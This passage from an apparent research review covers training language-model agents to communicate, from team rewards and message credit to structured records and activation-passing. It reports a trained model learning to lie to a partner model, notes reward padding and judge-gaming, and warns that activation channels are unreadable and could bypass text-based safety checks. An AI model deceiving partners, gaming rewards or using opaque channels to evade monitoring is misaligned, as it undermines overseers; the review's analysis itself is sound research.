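Hua and colleagues applied their method after the models' ordinary alignment tuning, while Vaduguru and colleagues applied theirs to a base model and never turned it into an assistant. Neither team checked whether the new habit would survive ordinary preference training afterwards. Doing so could test more directly whether typical chat preferences harm communication. If a model that had learned to shorten "the Seattle Christmas parade" to "the parade" went back to the longer phrase after training on those preferences, that would be good evidence that they do.

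Developers would also have to extend the method beyond naming things. Vaduguru and colleagues suggest that their two measures, success and length, could apply to more complex tasks. For a brief to a subagent, success would mean that the subagent did the job properly. The main obstacle is time. The photograph games needed about 40,000 guesses (500 games, 20 turns and four descriptions per turn), which is practical when a guess takes a moment but not when each one takes an hour of programming. Success is also a narrow goal. Vaduguru and colleagues point out that a model could persuade someone to buy a product in very few words by leaving out what the buyer ought to know.

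### Whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar models

A sender could learn habits that work only with the receiver it trained with. How much this matters depends on which receivers it had during training and testing.

| Study | Receiver in training | Receivers in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | None (television scripts) | GPT-4o-mini |
| Vaduguru and colleagues, photographs | A fine-tuned Gemma 3 | People and GPT-5 mini |
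| Wright and Suhr | A model of human gaze, or Molmo | People and Qwen2.5-VL |
| Tang and colleagues | People, or LLaVA | People |
| Chaudhuri and Ghosh | A copy of the sender's original model | The same copy |

The most encouraging result is that a sender Vaduguru and colleagues trained with one Gemma model also worked with people and with GPT-5 mini. When they applied the method to another base model, Pixtral, its messages to GPT-5 mini became about 13% shorter. Tang and colleagues found that a sender trained with a machine receiver did nearly as well with people as one trained with people (66.7% compared with 69.2%).

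Wright and Suhr's experiments show how this can go wrong. One sender, trained with an ordinary machine receiver that guessed again after every token, began to put extra spaces in 53% of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of a word. The researchers suspect that the extra tokens gave the receiver more chances to guess right. With Qwen2.5-VL as the receiver, this sender had one of the best combined scores for accuracy and length. But people who heard its descriptions through a speech synthesiser found the target 73.9% of the time, slightly less often than with the untrained model, and asked to see the text more often. Another sender occasionally wrote only coordinates, which mean much more to a model trained to point at pixels than to a person.

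A training method that works for one sender can also fail for another. When Wright and Suhr applied the word-by-word gaze reward to LLaVA, its success with Qwen2.5-VL fell from 28.3% to 20.5%, and its success with PaliGemma, a smaller model, fell slightly. They had kept the settings that suited Molmo, so tuning them for LLaVA might help.

An obvious remedy is to train with several different receivers. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. A sender wrote out its reasoning, and three models from different companies each continued from part of it without seeing the sender's answer. The sender earned a reward whenever one of them reached the same answer, right or wrong. Its reasoning became slightly easier to read, as rated by another model, and about 5% shorter on three of four benchmarks.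 The receivers needed 8% fewer tokens on average to finish the reasoning.

Training with a variety of receivers seemed to make the sender more likely to admit when a hint had changed its answer. On one set of hard puzzles, it admitted this 56.7% of the time before training, 59.3% after training with three different receivers, and 57.3% after training with three copies of its own model. After training with one randomly chosen receiver, the rate fell to 56.1%, and the sender also solved fewer puzzles than before. These differences are small, and the set had only 120 questions. The study also used only receivers from the training pool to test how much work the sender's reasoning saved, so it doesn't show that a fourth model would benefit.

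When a new receiver joins, a sender that has shortened its description to "the pot" should return to the longer version, because the new receiver hasn't learned the convention. Hua and colleagues trained their models to use the full phrase when they first mention something, but didn't train them to use it again for a new partner. They leave returning to longer language when a listener seems confused for future work. For a system that keeps starting new subagents, training could include pairs in which the long phrase is preferred after every change of receiver.

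## Training whole teams of models on shared results

A sender that has learned to write short, clear messages can still fail if the receiver ignores them or never asks questions. *Bridging the Capability Gap* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when developers train each member of a team separately. A planner may write steps that the model carrying them out can't follow, and a capable executor may struggle with a weak planner's steps. The alternative is to train the models while they work together and reward them for the team's results.

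### How a team reward works

In the simplest version, several models exchange messages until they produce an answer, and a program scores it. Training then makes everything they wrote more likely if the team did better than usual on that task, and less likely if it did worse. Suppose a planner and a solver attempt the same maths problem eight times and get it right six times. The average score is 0.75, so each message in a successful attempt gets a credit of 0.25 and each message in a failed one gets −0.75. The developer can update all the models or only some of them. If the members are copies of one model with different prompts, each update changes the whole team.

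An early method, *Optima* (2024), trained teams of models to succeed at tasks while using few tokens to communicate. It used a form of tree search to find good conversations, then trained the models on them with methods that included DPO. Teams trained this way did better than models that debated without such training.

When a team shares one score, useful and useless messages receive the same reward. In a successful attempt, "Great idea, let's proceed!" receives the same 0.25 as the message that caught the mistake. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, warn that this can encourage free-riding, in which one agent contributes little but still gets the reward. To address this, they compare the team's result with the result when one agent is missing. This method often helped pairs of models with maths, though the gains varied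 between models and datasets.

### What a single message is worth

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, go a step further and estimate the value of individual messages, with a method called C3. The value of a message *m* is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid h,m]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid h,m']$$

Here R is the team's final score, h is everything written before the message, m′ is another message that the same model might have written at that point, and 𝔼 is the average over many runs. Suppose a team succeeds 62% of the time after the planner writes "check the negative solutions too", and 50% of the time when a program replaces that message with others the planner might have written. The message is then worth 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12.

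C3 estimates this by rewinding the conversation to the point before the message, inserting an alternative and letting the rest of the team finish. Replacing a message has an advantage over removing an agent, because later agents still receive the kind of input they expect. Removal also measures the value of the agent's presence, which is the same whether its message was good or bad.

The rewinding has to be exact, but restoring the text doesn't undo changes an agent has made outside the recorded conversation, such as on a live website.

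These estimates are also noisy. With four runs of each version, the standard error of the 0.12 in the example would be about 0.35. Reducing the error to 0.06 would take roughly 135 runs of each version. Training can tolerate a lot of noise because it averages over many messages, but the estimates must still contain some signal.

In a team of two, C3's ranking of alternative messages, based on four runs per message, had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 runs. Two separate 16-run rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to improve. A network trained to predict the values from the same data reached only 0.29.

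Opening messages were much harder to rank reliably in longer chains. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the runs in half and ranked the alternatives separately on each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.64 in a team of two, 0.15 in a team of five and 0.01 in a team of ten. The correlation fell mainly because the choice of opening message made almost no difference to the final score in the longest chain.

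They also used C3 to train pairs of Qwen3-4B copies, with one writing a plan and the other a solution. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the pairs solved 82.8% of the problems on MATH500, a competition maths benchmark. Pairs trained on one shared score solved 74.5%, and those trained with a predictive network solved 69.3%. The benefit looks smaller in a second experiment with a 2,048-token limit, where C3 raised the average over four benchmarks by 2.3 points and the predictive network raised it by 1.2. Part of the first gain may therefore have come from learning to finish within a tight limit.

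### Rewarding statements and questions

Few methods give credit to individual messages. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed 84 papers and systems up to early May 2026, classifying them by the smallest unit that receives a reward or credit:

| Smallest unit | Entries |
|---|---|
| Agent | 23 |
| Role, such as planner or critic | 10 |
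| Decision by the orchestrator | 8 |
| Turn | 5 |
| Message | 2 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Of the two message-level entries, only C3 estimates what would have happened with a different message. The other rewards messages based on how a debate turns out. Zhang chose the survey's entries by hand, so the counts don't measure the whole field. Zhang also warns that when a judge scores messages directly, models may pad them to collect partial credit.

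*Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (2026) uses later messages in a conversation to judge each token of an earlier reply. The model computes each token's probability with and without the later messages, and the difference is that token's credit.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, avoid both reruns and judges by training on a task simple enough to calculate what each fact is worth. Two to four copies of a model have to choose the best of four options. Each option has a rating of −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, and each agent sees only part of the table. Their method, CoSIR, scores how surprising the right option *y*\* would be to the team:

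$$\Phi=-\sum_i \log_2 P(y^*\mid K_i)$$

K_i is what agent i knows, and P is the probability that a perfect reasoner with that knowledge would give the right option. An agent's reward for a statement is the amount by which it lowers Φ. If sharing a rating raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, the agent earns two bits. Repeating a rating that everyone knows earns nothing, and every statement carries a small penalty. Agents are also penalized for inventing ratings, even if those ratings point to the right option. For asking a question, an agent earns the reward that a truthful answer would earn. Agents are also rewarded for using what they have heard.

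Chen, Lin and colleagues then tested the models on seven collaboration tasks that weren't in their training, including maths discussions and questions whose evidence was split between agents. The table shows the average of the seven scores.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the team's result only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6% | 47.8% | 51.1% |
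| Gemma 3 4B | 29.7% | 30.2% | 33.7% |

Both kinds of training used the same game, so the difference between them comes from how the rewards worked. When rewarded only for a shared result, two of the three models learned almost nothing that transferred.

The conversations also changed, but not by much. On a task with hidden facts, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74% of their private facts after training, up from 69%. Across the three models, agents ignored a teammate's input in 23% of conversations, down from 26%, and went ahead without a clarification they needed in 32%, down from 36%. Agents withheld information in about 19% of conversations both before and after training.

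### A planner and an executor

The method that Zhu and colleagues propose, MOAT, trains a planner and an executor in turn. The planner breaks a task into steps, and the executor turns them into tool calls, such as a calculation or a click on a web page. Both first learn the basics from example solutions, then go through two rounds of the following:

1. The planner writes 15 plans for each task.
2. A program measures how readily the executor would produce the correct tool calls after reading each plan.
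3. The best and worst plans form a preference pair, and the planner trains on these pairs with DPO.
4. The executor writes tool calls for all the plans, a larger model corrects its mistakes, and the executor trains on the results.

The measure in step 2 is perplexity:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i}\log P(a_i\mid a_{<i},x,s)\right)$$

Here x is the task, s is the plan, and a is the correct series of tool calls. Lower perplexity is better. If the executor gives every part of the series a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. As in the photograph games of Vaduguru and colleagues, the receiver determines which text counts as preferred. This isn't strictly a reward for the team's result, because the planner gets no signal about whether the final answer was right.

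| Model | Familiar tasks: separate / joint training | New tasks: separate / joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.1% / 44.1% | 49.6% / 52.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.2% / 46.3% | 49.2% / 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.3% / 56.8% | 59.1% / 60.4% |

To find the source of the gains, Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested Llama 2 on two web tasks. The full method averaged 46.8, compared with 44.1 for separately trained models. It averaged 46.2 without the executor's training and 44.2 without the planner's, so nearly all of the improvement came from better plans. Training the models separately for the same number of passes through the data brought no consistent improvement on one of the tasks, so extra training doesn't explain the gains.

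However, better plans aren't necessarily better communication. A plan that makes the correct tool calls easy to predict may be clearer, or it may just contain a better solution. The new plans were easier for Mistral's executor to follow in maths, where perplexity fell from 3.5 to 2.6. In question answering, perplexity hardly changed (1.41 to 1.40), yet the score on one benchmark rose from 49% to 56%.

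### A main agent and its subagents

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained the arrangement that many commercial systems use, in which a main agent delegates searches to subagents. Both roles started from Qwen3-30B-A3B but had separate weights. The method, M-GRPO, compares each attempt with the average, as GRPO does, but separately for each role. The main agent's reward is 10% for a valid format and 90% for a correct answer. The subagent's reward is

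$$0.1\,r_{\text{format}}+0.4\,r_{\text{main}}+0.5\,r_{\text{expert}}$$

where r_main is 1 if the main agent's final answer is correct, and r_expert is a language model's rating of the subagent's own work. Either agent gets nothing if its format is invalid.

Suppose a subagent's search earns a rating of 0.8. The subagent's total reward is 0.9 if the main agent then answers correctly, and 0.5 if it doesn't. Hong and colleagues explain the weights as a compromise. A good search would often lose credit because of another agent's mistake if the final answer counted for too much, but subagents could learn to get high ratings from the judge without helping the team if the rating did.

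The number of searches also differs between attempts, which makes it awkward to train on them in equal batches, so the program randomly duplicates or drops subagent records until every attempt has eight.

Hong and colleagues found that teams did better on three web research benchmarks when both agents were trained than when only the main agent was. During training, both kinds of team earned more reward than a single agent with all the search tools. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of final scores.

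Their two case studies suggest different reasons for the gains. In one, a puzzle about a Rubik's cube, training improved the main agent's own work rather than the messages between agents. Before training, the main agent started by sending a subagent to search the web, and afterwards it started with a reasoning tool.

The other case involved finding where people had recorded clownfish outside their native range before 2020. The researchers attribute the improvement to a clearer brief, which added that pet owners had released the fish. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the old brief already gave the species, the data source, the date and the need for postal codes, while the new one left out the codes and identified the fish only by the film *Finding Nemo*. The later search may simply have gone better.

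### What developers disclose

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has published the most about training a commercial model to run a team. According to Zhang, Kimi K2.5 learned through reinforcement learning when to create subagents, with up to 100 of them and 1,500 steps in one job. Moonshot rewarded the model for the task result, with one bonus for real gains from working in parallel and another when subagents finished their work. The second bonus discouraged the model from starting subagents that do nothing useful. Moonshot reduced both bonuses to zero over training, so by the end only the task result counted.

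This reward doesn't directly measure whether a brief is clear, although a bad brief could worsen the result. Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to repeat the training.

The public documents that Zhang reviewed for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe how agents work in parallel, but not whether developers trained the models for it. The claim that developers now train models to write for other models is therefore plausible but poorly documented. Academic results may have little bearing on these systems, since most published methods use conversations of 10 to 100 steps.

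### Training a strong model to stay intelligible

Models that train together could develop a language that only they understand. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prevent this. A strong "senior" model and a frozen, weaker "junior" model write one answer together, with a coin toss deciding which model writes each word. If the final answer is correct, the senior trains on the text. The senior can therefore succeed only by writing text that the junior can continue without making the final answer wrong.

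In the main experiment, both models were versions of Llama 2 7B. The senior had specialised in school maths problems and had learned to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets. The junior didn't use this notation. Within 20 training updates, the share of the senior's answers with this notation fell from 99% to 0%. When the senior trained in the same way on answers it had written alone, the share stayed at 99%, so the change came from working with the junior.

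The senior's solo accuracy fell from 39% to 33% over those 20 updates and later settled at around 30%, compared with the junior's 24%. A refined version, which also learned from failed answers and gave less weight to the junior's words, kept accuracy at about 40% and still eliminated the notation. In other experiments, the junior wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, and the senior switched from English to the junior's language.

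Imitation may be a simpler explanation for part of this. In the main experiments, the senior trained on the whole text, including the junior's words, so it may have dropped the brackets because it was imitating the junior rather than because the brackets had caused failures. The refined version still gave the junior's words 20% of full weight. Training only on the senior's own words would be a cleaner test.

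Tandem training would be an obvious way to try to reduce the dense private jargon that users of coding agents complain about. A senior model could share its reports with a junior that hadn't seen the earlier work. But West and colleagues have so far tested it only on school maths with old, small models, and in those tests the junior could always read the original question.

### When agents have different goals

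Team rewards suit agents with a common goal. Agents that negotiate for different people or companies have different goals, and training each agent on its own results can go wrong. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, studied this with social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by playing selfishly but everyone is worse off if they all do.

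In one game, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, each player's private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines who values a coin at 10 points and who at 1. The players exchange one message each, then state how many coins they want. They average 50 points per round if the player who values the coins more always gets all ten, and 27.5 if both always claim everything and get five each.

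Ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent rewarded for its own points, made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in every game. In the coin game, they told each other honestly which hand they had, but then each claimed all the coins, so their honesty didn't help the pair. In a single run against a frozen GPT-5 nano, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also learned to sometimes lie about who had the better hand, and GPT-5 nano accepted the misleading proposals.

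Rewarding both agents for their combined points produced good cooperators, but greedy opponents easily exploited them. A team reward may therefore be unsafe for an agent that will also interact with unfamiliar agents.

Piche and colleagues had more success with Advantage Alignment, an existing method that they adapted to language models. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average at that point. Ordinary training reinforces an agent's action in round t according to its own advantage, A¹. Advantage Alignment uses

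$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

where A² is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the second term, and γ gives less weight to rounds further back. Take β and γ as 1, and suppose an action costs the agent 1 point but gains its partner 3. If the agent's advantages in earlier rounds add up to +2, the total is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so training encourages the generous action. If they add up to −2, the total is −7, and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous when the game has gone well for it and to hold back when it hasn't.

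In the prisoner's dilemma, this produced tit-for-tat, in which a player copies its partner's last move. In the coin game, six of eight training runs led to agents that cooperated with each other and achieved nearly the greatest possible joint benefit. When the researchers trained new agents to beat the agents from these six runs, the new agents learned to cooperate instead. All the games had only two players.

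### Better messages or better work?

A team that scores higher after training may communicate better, or its members may just have become better at their own jobs. Several controls can help to separate these explanations:

| Control | What it separates | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Equal training without a partner | Teamwork from extra training | Joint training and tandem training both passed |
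| Trained models tested alone | Communication from individual ability | CoSIR models changed by −0.6 to +0.8 points |
| Trained and untrained members mixed | The sender's gains from the receiver's | In joint training, mostly the planner's |
| Messages reworded with the same facts | Clear wording from better content | None in these studies, it seems |

CoSIR provides the best evidence that team training can improve messages. Its models shared more facts and did better in teams, while their scores on standard tests of maths, knowledge and following instructions barely changed. Some of the gain may come from models using their teammates' messages better, since the training rewarded that too. M-GRPO provides the weakest evidence, because its curves would look the same whether the subagent got better at searching or the main agent got better at writing briefs.

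An easy control would be to have another model rewrite the trained planner's steps in the untrained planner's style without changing their content. If the executor did just as well with the rewritten steps, the planner would have learned to plan better rather than to explain better.

The CoSIR results, like those from prompting and from training single senders, don't show whether the models lacked practice or had learned bad habits from alignment tuning. Giving base and tuned versions of a model the same practice in the rating game would help to tell these apart. If tuning caused the problem, the tuned version should do worse than the base version at first, and practice should close the gap.

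## Replacing free text with fixed records or internal states

With prompting, fine-tuning and team training, models still communicate in ordinary language. If language itself is the problem, these repairs can only partly help, and alignment tuning may not be the cause. Researchers have tried restricting what a written message may contain, and they have also tried replacing words with numbers passed from inside one model into another.

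### The argument that words lose information

Zhou and colleagues start from the difference between a model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and the text it writes. Many different states can lead to the same message, so a receiver can't work back from the message to the exact state *h* that produced it. It can only form an estimate, *ĥ*. Over a conversation of T turns, the total loss is

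$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_t-\hat h_t\rVert^2\right]$$

where each term is the average squared distance between the sender's state and the receiver's estimate. Zhou and colleagues argue that this loss can't reach zero while models use ordinary text, and that the errors build up as agents pass messages along. For example, a model that is 60% sure a hotel is full and one that is 95% sure might both write "the hotel is full".

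The paper has no experiments, and its argument that lost information leads to failed teamwork is doubtful. The formula counts every lost detail, even those the receiver can't use. An agent that books trains, for example, doesn't need to reproduce the hotel agent's whole state. The sender can also state the important part ("probably full, but I'm only 60% sure"), and the receiver can request clarification.

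The maze results are also evidence against a general limit on how well models can communicate in language. Pairs of GPT-5 copies nearly always reached the goal and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini copies almost never did, although both used ordinary language. Language could still be inefficient, or poorly suited to information that is hard to describe.

Zhou and colleagues also blame next-token training, which they think gives a model no stable sense of which agent it is. Base models are trained this way too, so the criticism would apply to them as much as to tuned models.

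### A fixed record of actions and evidence

*What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) proposes PACT, a message format that requires no training. An agent can reason freely, but it adds only a short record to the shared conversation. The record has three fields: the action taken or needed next, the state (the evidence behind it), and the result that other agents can use.

In their example, two agents have to find out which of two magazines started first, and each has only some of the documents.

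| | Free text, about 480 tokens | PACT record, about 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | About 420 tokens of private deliberation | None |
| What the sender needs | Asks politely whether the partner has anything on *First for Women* | Action: the founding year of *First for Women* |
| Evidence | Mentions a paragraph on *Arthur's Magazine* | State: a sentence from the document that gives 1844 |
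| Finding | It looks like "around 1844", but the sender isn't fully certain | Result: 1844; the other date is still missing |

Most of the saving comes from removing private reasoning, which a developer could do without a special format. The free-text message also made the year sound uncertain, although the document stated it plainly. Alignment tuning could cause this kind of politeness and hedging, but a single illustrative example from a tuned model can't show that it does.

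Huang and colleagues tested PACT with Qwen3 models in two settings. In the first, two agents held different parts of the evidence for a question. In the second, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in sequence. Each cell shows the score, followed by the number of tokens per problem. The score is word overlap with the right answer in the first setting and average accuracy in the second.

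| Method | Split evidence, 8B | Split evidence, 32B | Sequence, 8B | Sequence, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, whole history | 59.5 / 9,384 | 50.1 / 8,857 | 61.1 / 26,884 | 68.0 / 32,762 |
| Free text, latest message only | 68.6 / 7,281 | 54.2 / 5,871 | 67.2 / 28,191 | 71.8 / 21,939 |
| Debate | 69.6 / 13,520 | 60.3 / 12,258 | 69.2 / 107,196 | 73.6 / 99,676 |
| PACT | 69.9 / 6,704 | 61.5 / 4,821 | 69.5 / 24,187 | 73.7 / 19,083 |

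PACT scored highest and used the fewest tokens in all four columns. It scored much higher than free text with the whole history, but for the 8B model, showing each agent only the latest message produced most of the same gain. Clutter in the shared history therefore explains a good part of the problem. PACT's main advantage over debate was that it used fewer tokens.

Other ways of shortening messages were less reliable. Turning off the models' long reasoning worked well with split evidence but badly in the sequence. Passing on only the conclusion worked well in the sequence but badly with split evidence, because an agent with half the evidence needs the other half from its partner. Passing on only the work product, such as a plan, roughly tripled the number of tokens used with split evidence. The agents took more turns, apparently because they no longer signalled that they had finished.

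Removing a single field also lowered the score. With split evidence and the 8B model, it fell from 69.9 to 64.9 without the action field and to 65.2 without the state field. The action field often holds a request to the partner, so it gives the sender a fixed place for a question it might otherwise leave out.

Huang and colleagues then added PACT to two coding agents that fix real software issues. With PACT, OpenHands solved 115 of 500 issues, up from 97, and used 10% fewer tokens per solved issue. SWE-agent solved 121, down from 128, but read half as many tokens. Chance could explain the changes in solved issues, but the reduction in tokens for SWE-agent is clear. SWE-agent is a single agent that rereads its own earlier messages, so the format also seems to help when the sender and receiver are the same model.

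### A channel of one word

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* used the most restricted channel. Four different models played a Stag Hunt, and each could broadcast only one word before choosing. If all four hunted the stag, each earned 10 points, but if anyone hunted a hare, the stag hunters earned nothing. Cooperation rose from 0% without communication to 96.7% with it.

In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, the channel raised cooperation from 52.2% to 100%. In cooperative rounds, 73% of the messages were "stag". Words such as "together" worked less well, probably because they didn't name an action.

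This shows that tuned models can use a very narrow channel well when one word contains everything the others need. Because the comparison was with no communication, the result doesn't show that one word works better than free conversation.

A narrow channel can also increase cooperation without making agents better off. In a game where players pay into a common pot and can punish each other, one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128. Players who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the researchers made the pot more generous, contributions reached 100% and payoffs rose slightly.

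### How a receiver takes in another model's internal state

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of often several thousand numbers that represents what the model has computed so far. To write, the model turns the last token's final activation into probabilities for the next token and picks a token, which discards most of the detail in the activation.

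The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) compares three things a model could send instead of text. Embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model, contain no results of its later processing. Activations (also called hidden states) contain some of these results, and the key-value cache, which lets a model look back at earlier text, contains the most.

The simplest method replaces a single activation. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) run the sender up to layer 26 and take the activation of its last token, which contains information from the whole prompt. They run the receiver to the same layer, replace its last token's activation with the sender's, and let the receiver continue. They chose layer 26 because it worked roughly best in two small games. Adding or averaging the two activations worked less well overall, perhaps because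 the result is unlike anything the receiver normally processes. The method needs no training, but an optional linear map, trained once per pair of models on 3,072 ordinary sentences, can translate the sender's activations into the receiver's activation space.

Interlat, from Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, passes on a whole sequence. The sender writes a plan, and the system collects the last-layer activation behind each token. An adapter, a small trained network, rescales these activations, and the receiver reads them in place of words. The receiver has to learn to use them, with the loss

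$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_S L_{\text{sep}}+\lambda_A L_{\text{align}}$$

The first term rewards the right response. The second falls when the receiver reacts differently to the right message than to a message from another task, so that it can't ignore what it receives. The third keeps the receiver's predictions close to those it would make after reading the plan in words. The constants λ weight the last two terms. During training, some messages begin with words from the plan and then switch to activations. Without this mixture, success on familiar household tasks fell from 70% to 33%, and without the adapter it fell to 4%.

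*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduces LatentMAS, which passes one agent's key-value cache to another without any training. A system can join the two caches at every layer. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that a model's next token depends on earlier text only through this cache, so the receiver can continue as if it had read the sender's text. Both agents normally have to be copies of the same model.

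Each message in *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines six vectors, which replace the explanation, with a short text such as "My answer is A". In the first stage of training, the model answers each question twice, once with the explanation in words and once with the six vectors. Training makes the model's internal states just before the two answers more similar. In the second stage, two agents practise reading each other's messages. Without that stage, 22% of the outputs had format errors.

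### Do internal states beat words?

| Method | Compared with text | Cost | Can the models differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and Li | Formal logic: 47% vs 37%; school maths: 64% vs 75% | Under a quarter of the computation | Yes, if their activations are similar enough or a linear map translates them |
| Interlat | Household tasks: 70.5% vs 67.1%; competition maths: 36.9% vs 38.4% | Up to 24 times faster with compressed messages | Yes, with training |
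| HyLaT | Eight sets of questions: 57.8% vs 58.4% | 72 tokens vs 505 | Yes, with an extra adapter |
| LatentMAS | Average reported gain of 2.8% | Fewer tokens and faster | No |

The savings are much clearer than the gains in accuracy. Ramesh and Li report an improvement of up to 27% over debate in words, but this is a relative gain, from 37% to 47% on 100 logic questions. Their method also beat debate in 48 of the 57 subjects of a broad benchmark, which is stronger evidence, but it did clearly worse on school maths. A linear map trained on similar maths problems raised the maths score from 64% to 78%, slightly above debate.

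One of their small games helps show why activations work better than written messages. The sender reads that Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens, and the receiver has to name the country she is in. An 8-billion-parameter Llama receiver was right 2% of the time with no message, 77% with a written message and 83% with an activation. A single model given both prompts was right 86% of the time, and the receiver would have had the same text as that model if the sender had copied out its prompt. The written messages therefore seem to have done worse because the sender worded them poorly, not because words couldn't carry the information.

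HyLaT provides the fairest comparison, because Mou and colleagues also trained a text-only version on the same data. Three agents exchanging ordinary messages without this training averaged 49.5% on eight question sets. The trained text-only agents reached 58.4% and the HyLaT agents 57.8%, so the accuracy gain came from training, while the vectors made communication more efficient. Some of the gain may have little to do with communication, since five of the eight sets also supplied training questions. The models had only about a billion parameters.

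Interlat did better than trained text on familiar household tasks but only slightly better on unfamiliar ones (65.4% success compared with 64.9%). Cutting a message to eight vectors reduced the time to produce it from 9.2 seconds to 0.4, but on unfamiliar tasks the receiver then did worse than with no message. It succeeded 57% of the time, or 60% when the sender had learned to write compressed messages, compared with 62% without a message.

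A receiver can also benefit from another model's internal state without using what the sender worked out. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving LatentMAS receivers the cache from a different question. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on school maths was 93.7% with either cache. On medical questions it was 75.2% with the right cache and 74.8% with the wrong one, although blanking out the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points. The receiver needed a normal-looking cache to work properly, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from.

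The result changed when only the sender had the necessary facts. Cheng and colleagues invented names and code words, showed the pairings to the sender, and asked the receiver which of four names went with a given code word. Qwen3-8B was right every time when given the sender's cache and 24% of the time, about chance, when given a cache that lacked the answer. LatentMAS can therefore carry information, but ordinary benchmarks rarely require it to do so.

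Two other systems did much worse on this test. C2C, which translates caches between different models, got 23% right, and KVComm, which passes on only some layers, got 32%. Receivers that had the pairings in their prompts as plain text got at least 98% right in every version of the test. This shows again that text can carry such facts with negligible loss, though it isn't a direct comparison of text and caches, because no sender had to decide what to write.

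### What the two repairs say about the cause

Fixed records still use words, so when they improve results, the problem is probably what agents say or how much they make each other read. A gain from activations, which bypass words, could mean either that words can't carry the information or that the sender usually words it badly. The Acropolis game and the trained text-only agents suggest that wording and training matter more than the limits of words, at least in the tasks tested so far.

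None of these studies isolates the effect of alignment tuning. Du and colleagues used base models as receivers to keep the effects of instruction tuning out of their results, but their main senders were instruction-tuned and they had no tuned receivers for comparison. Huang and colleagues compared message formats, not training stages.

Researchers could combine the two comparisons by having a base sender and its tuned version each send both text and activations to the same receiver. If activations beat text by 4 points for the base sender and 12 points for the tuned one, tuning would probably have made the model worse at expressing its internal information in text. If the gain was 8 points for both, the cause would more likely be language itself or patterns learned before tuning. Tuning also changes the activations, so the receiver would need equal training with each sender.

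### What people can still read

A person can read a PACT record more easily than the message it replaces. If an agent books the wrong train, a developer can see whether the mistake was already in the evidence or came later. Developers can't trace mistakes this way when agents exchange activations, which Du and colleagues acknowledge makes debugging and monitoring harder. They also acknowledge that models could in theory use activations to get around text-based safety checks. Methods that exchange activations also need access to a model's internals, which companies that sell models through an online interface usually don't give customers.

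Ramesh and Li suggest translating an activation by finding out what it leads a receiver to believe. Zhou and colleagues accept that developers need readable text for debugging, and want a way to turn internal states into explanations for people. These explanations might still leave out part of what the agents exchanged.

HyLaT keeps answers and commitments in text, which also lets its agents work with agents that use only text. An observer could see that an agent changed its answer from B to A, but not why, because the explanation is in the vectors. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors remain opaque.

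It is also unclear how much the agents rely on the vectors they receive. Mou and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable when they added moderate noise to the vectors, and they attribute this to the answers being in text. But the agents may instead be mostly ignoring the vectors. Swapping in vectors from a different question, as Cheng and colleagues did with caches, would help to settle this, as would having agents exchange only their short answers. If accuracy held up in both tests, the agents could do without the vectors, which people can't read.
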